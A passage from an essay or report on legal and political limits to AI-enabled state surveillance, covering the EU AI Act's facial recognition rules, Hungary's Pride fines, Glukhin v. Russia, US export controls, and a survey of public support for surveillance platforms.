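The European Union has gone further than Congress. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The member state must first pass a law allowing these uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

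These rules would stop a police force from openly scanning every march for known activists, but a government has two easy ways around them. The Act does not apply to national security, and governments have a lot of freedom to decide what threatens it. The ban also covers only live recognition, so police may search recorded footage later under weaker rules for "high-risk" systems. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026 until the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. For someone who fears losing her job over a protest, it makes little difference whether the police identify her during the march or the next day.

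In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended banned Pride marches. Well over 100,000 people attended the Budapest march that June, far more than in earlier years. The threat of fines may have been less frightening because each person could expect a large crowd, as in Kuran's model. Hungarians could also expect to vote against their government the following year.

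The European Court of Human Rights ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the case of the lone demonstrator on the Moscow metro. It found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. The judges considered facial recognition highly intrusive and said that using it against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society. Russian law did not require the police to record when they used it, so the judges had to infer that they had, partly from how quickly officers found him.

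The judgment did not restrain Moscow. Russia had left the European human rights system in 2022 and passed a law against carrying out the court's new rulings. Its 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services. Sania and colleagues cite reports that police had used the metro's surveillance system to detain 141 people over protests by 2022, and had arrested some past protesters ahead of public holidays, before any protest had taken place. The ruling matters more in countries that still obey the court, where a protester can cite it before a national judge.

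### Export controls

Democracies can also try to keep surveillance technology from governments that would misuse it. In 2019 the United States restricted exports to Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek and other Chinese companies because of their part in the repression in Xinjiang. Since 2022 it has also restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, a policy Amodei supports.

Export controls can make surveillance more expensive, but they are unlikely to prevent it. Hikvision and Dahua remained the world's leading camera makers, and China can sell its own systems to countries that American firms refuse to supply. Chip controls matter most for training the largest models, but matching faces or sorting text messages takes far less computing. Export controls also don't restrict what a government buys from its own industry, so they cannot protect Americans from surveillance by American agencies.

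### What voters will accept

In a democracy, these laws last only if voters want them. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) asked people in five countries about a digital platform that would make dealing with the bureaucracy easier. The platform would also combine their data with sources such as street cameras and punish those who "violate law and order". They interviewed 2,462 Russians by phone and surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of the other four countries in autumn 2022. Some participants, chosen at random, were also told that the state could ban people from public transport for joining an unauthorised protest.

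| Country | Support without a reminder about protest | Effect of the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 74.8% | Significant fall |
| Russia | 70.1% | Fell to 45.9% |
| Turkey | 66.7% | Significant fall |
| Germany | 65.9% | Significant fall |
| United States | 45.9% | Fall not statistically significant |

Americans were already the most sceptical. Their smaller reaction may also reflect the survey's size. If it divided 1,000 people equally among its four groups, a fall of less than about nine percentage points would not have been statistically significant.

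Support did not clearly depend on whether a country was a democracy, though Estonians, who live in one, supported the platform most. In the four online surveys, people who were satisfied with public services supported it more, whereas the researchers had expected bad services to increase support. A government that performs well may therefore find it easier to build a system that a worse successor could misuse.

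In Russia, people who relied on state-controlled media were more supportive of surveillance. Public opposition can therefore restrain surveillance only if people learn how the state uses it. That requires reporters, courts that release documents, and observers willing to keep filming. If surveillance silences them, it removes one of the main obstacles to its own expansion.

Karpa and Rochlitz warn of a "ratchet effect" in countries that move between softer and harder forms of authoritarian rule, and include the United States among their examples. Surveillance might help such a country become more authoritarian and then keep it from turning back. But officials who answer to voters and auditors can dismantle a system. Amsterdam built software called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. The city found in testing that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often than Dutch citizens, and abandoned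 it after a series of audits. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues compared, it is the only one that a government has formally shut down.
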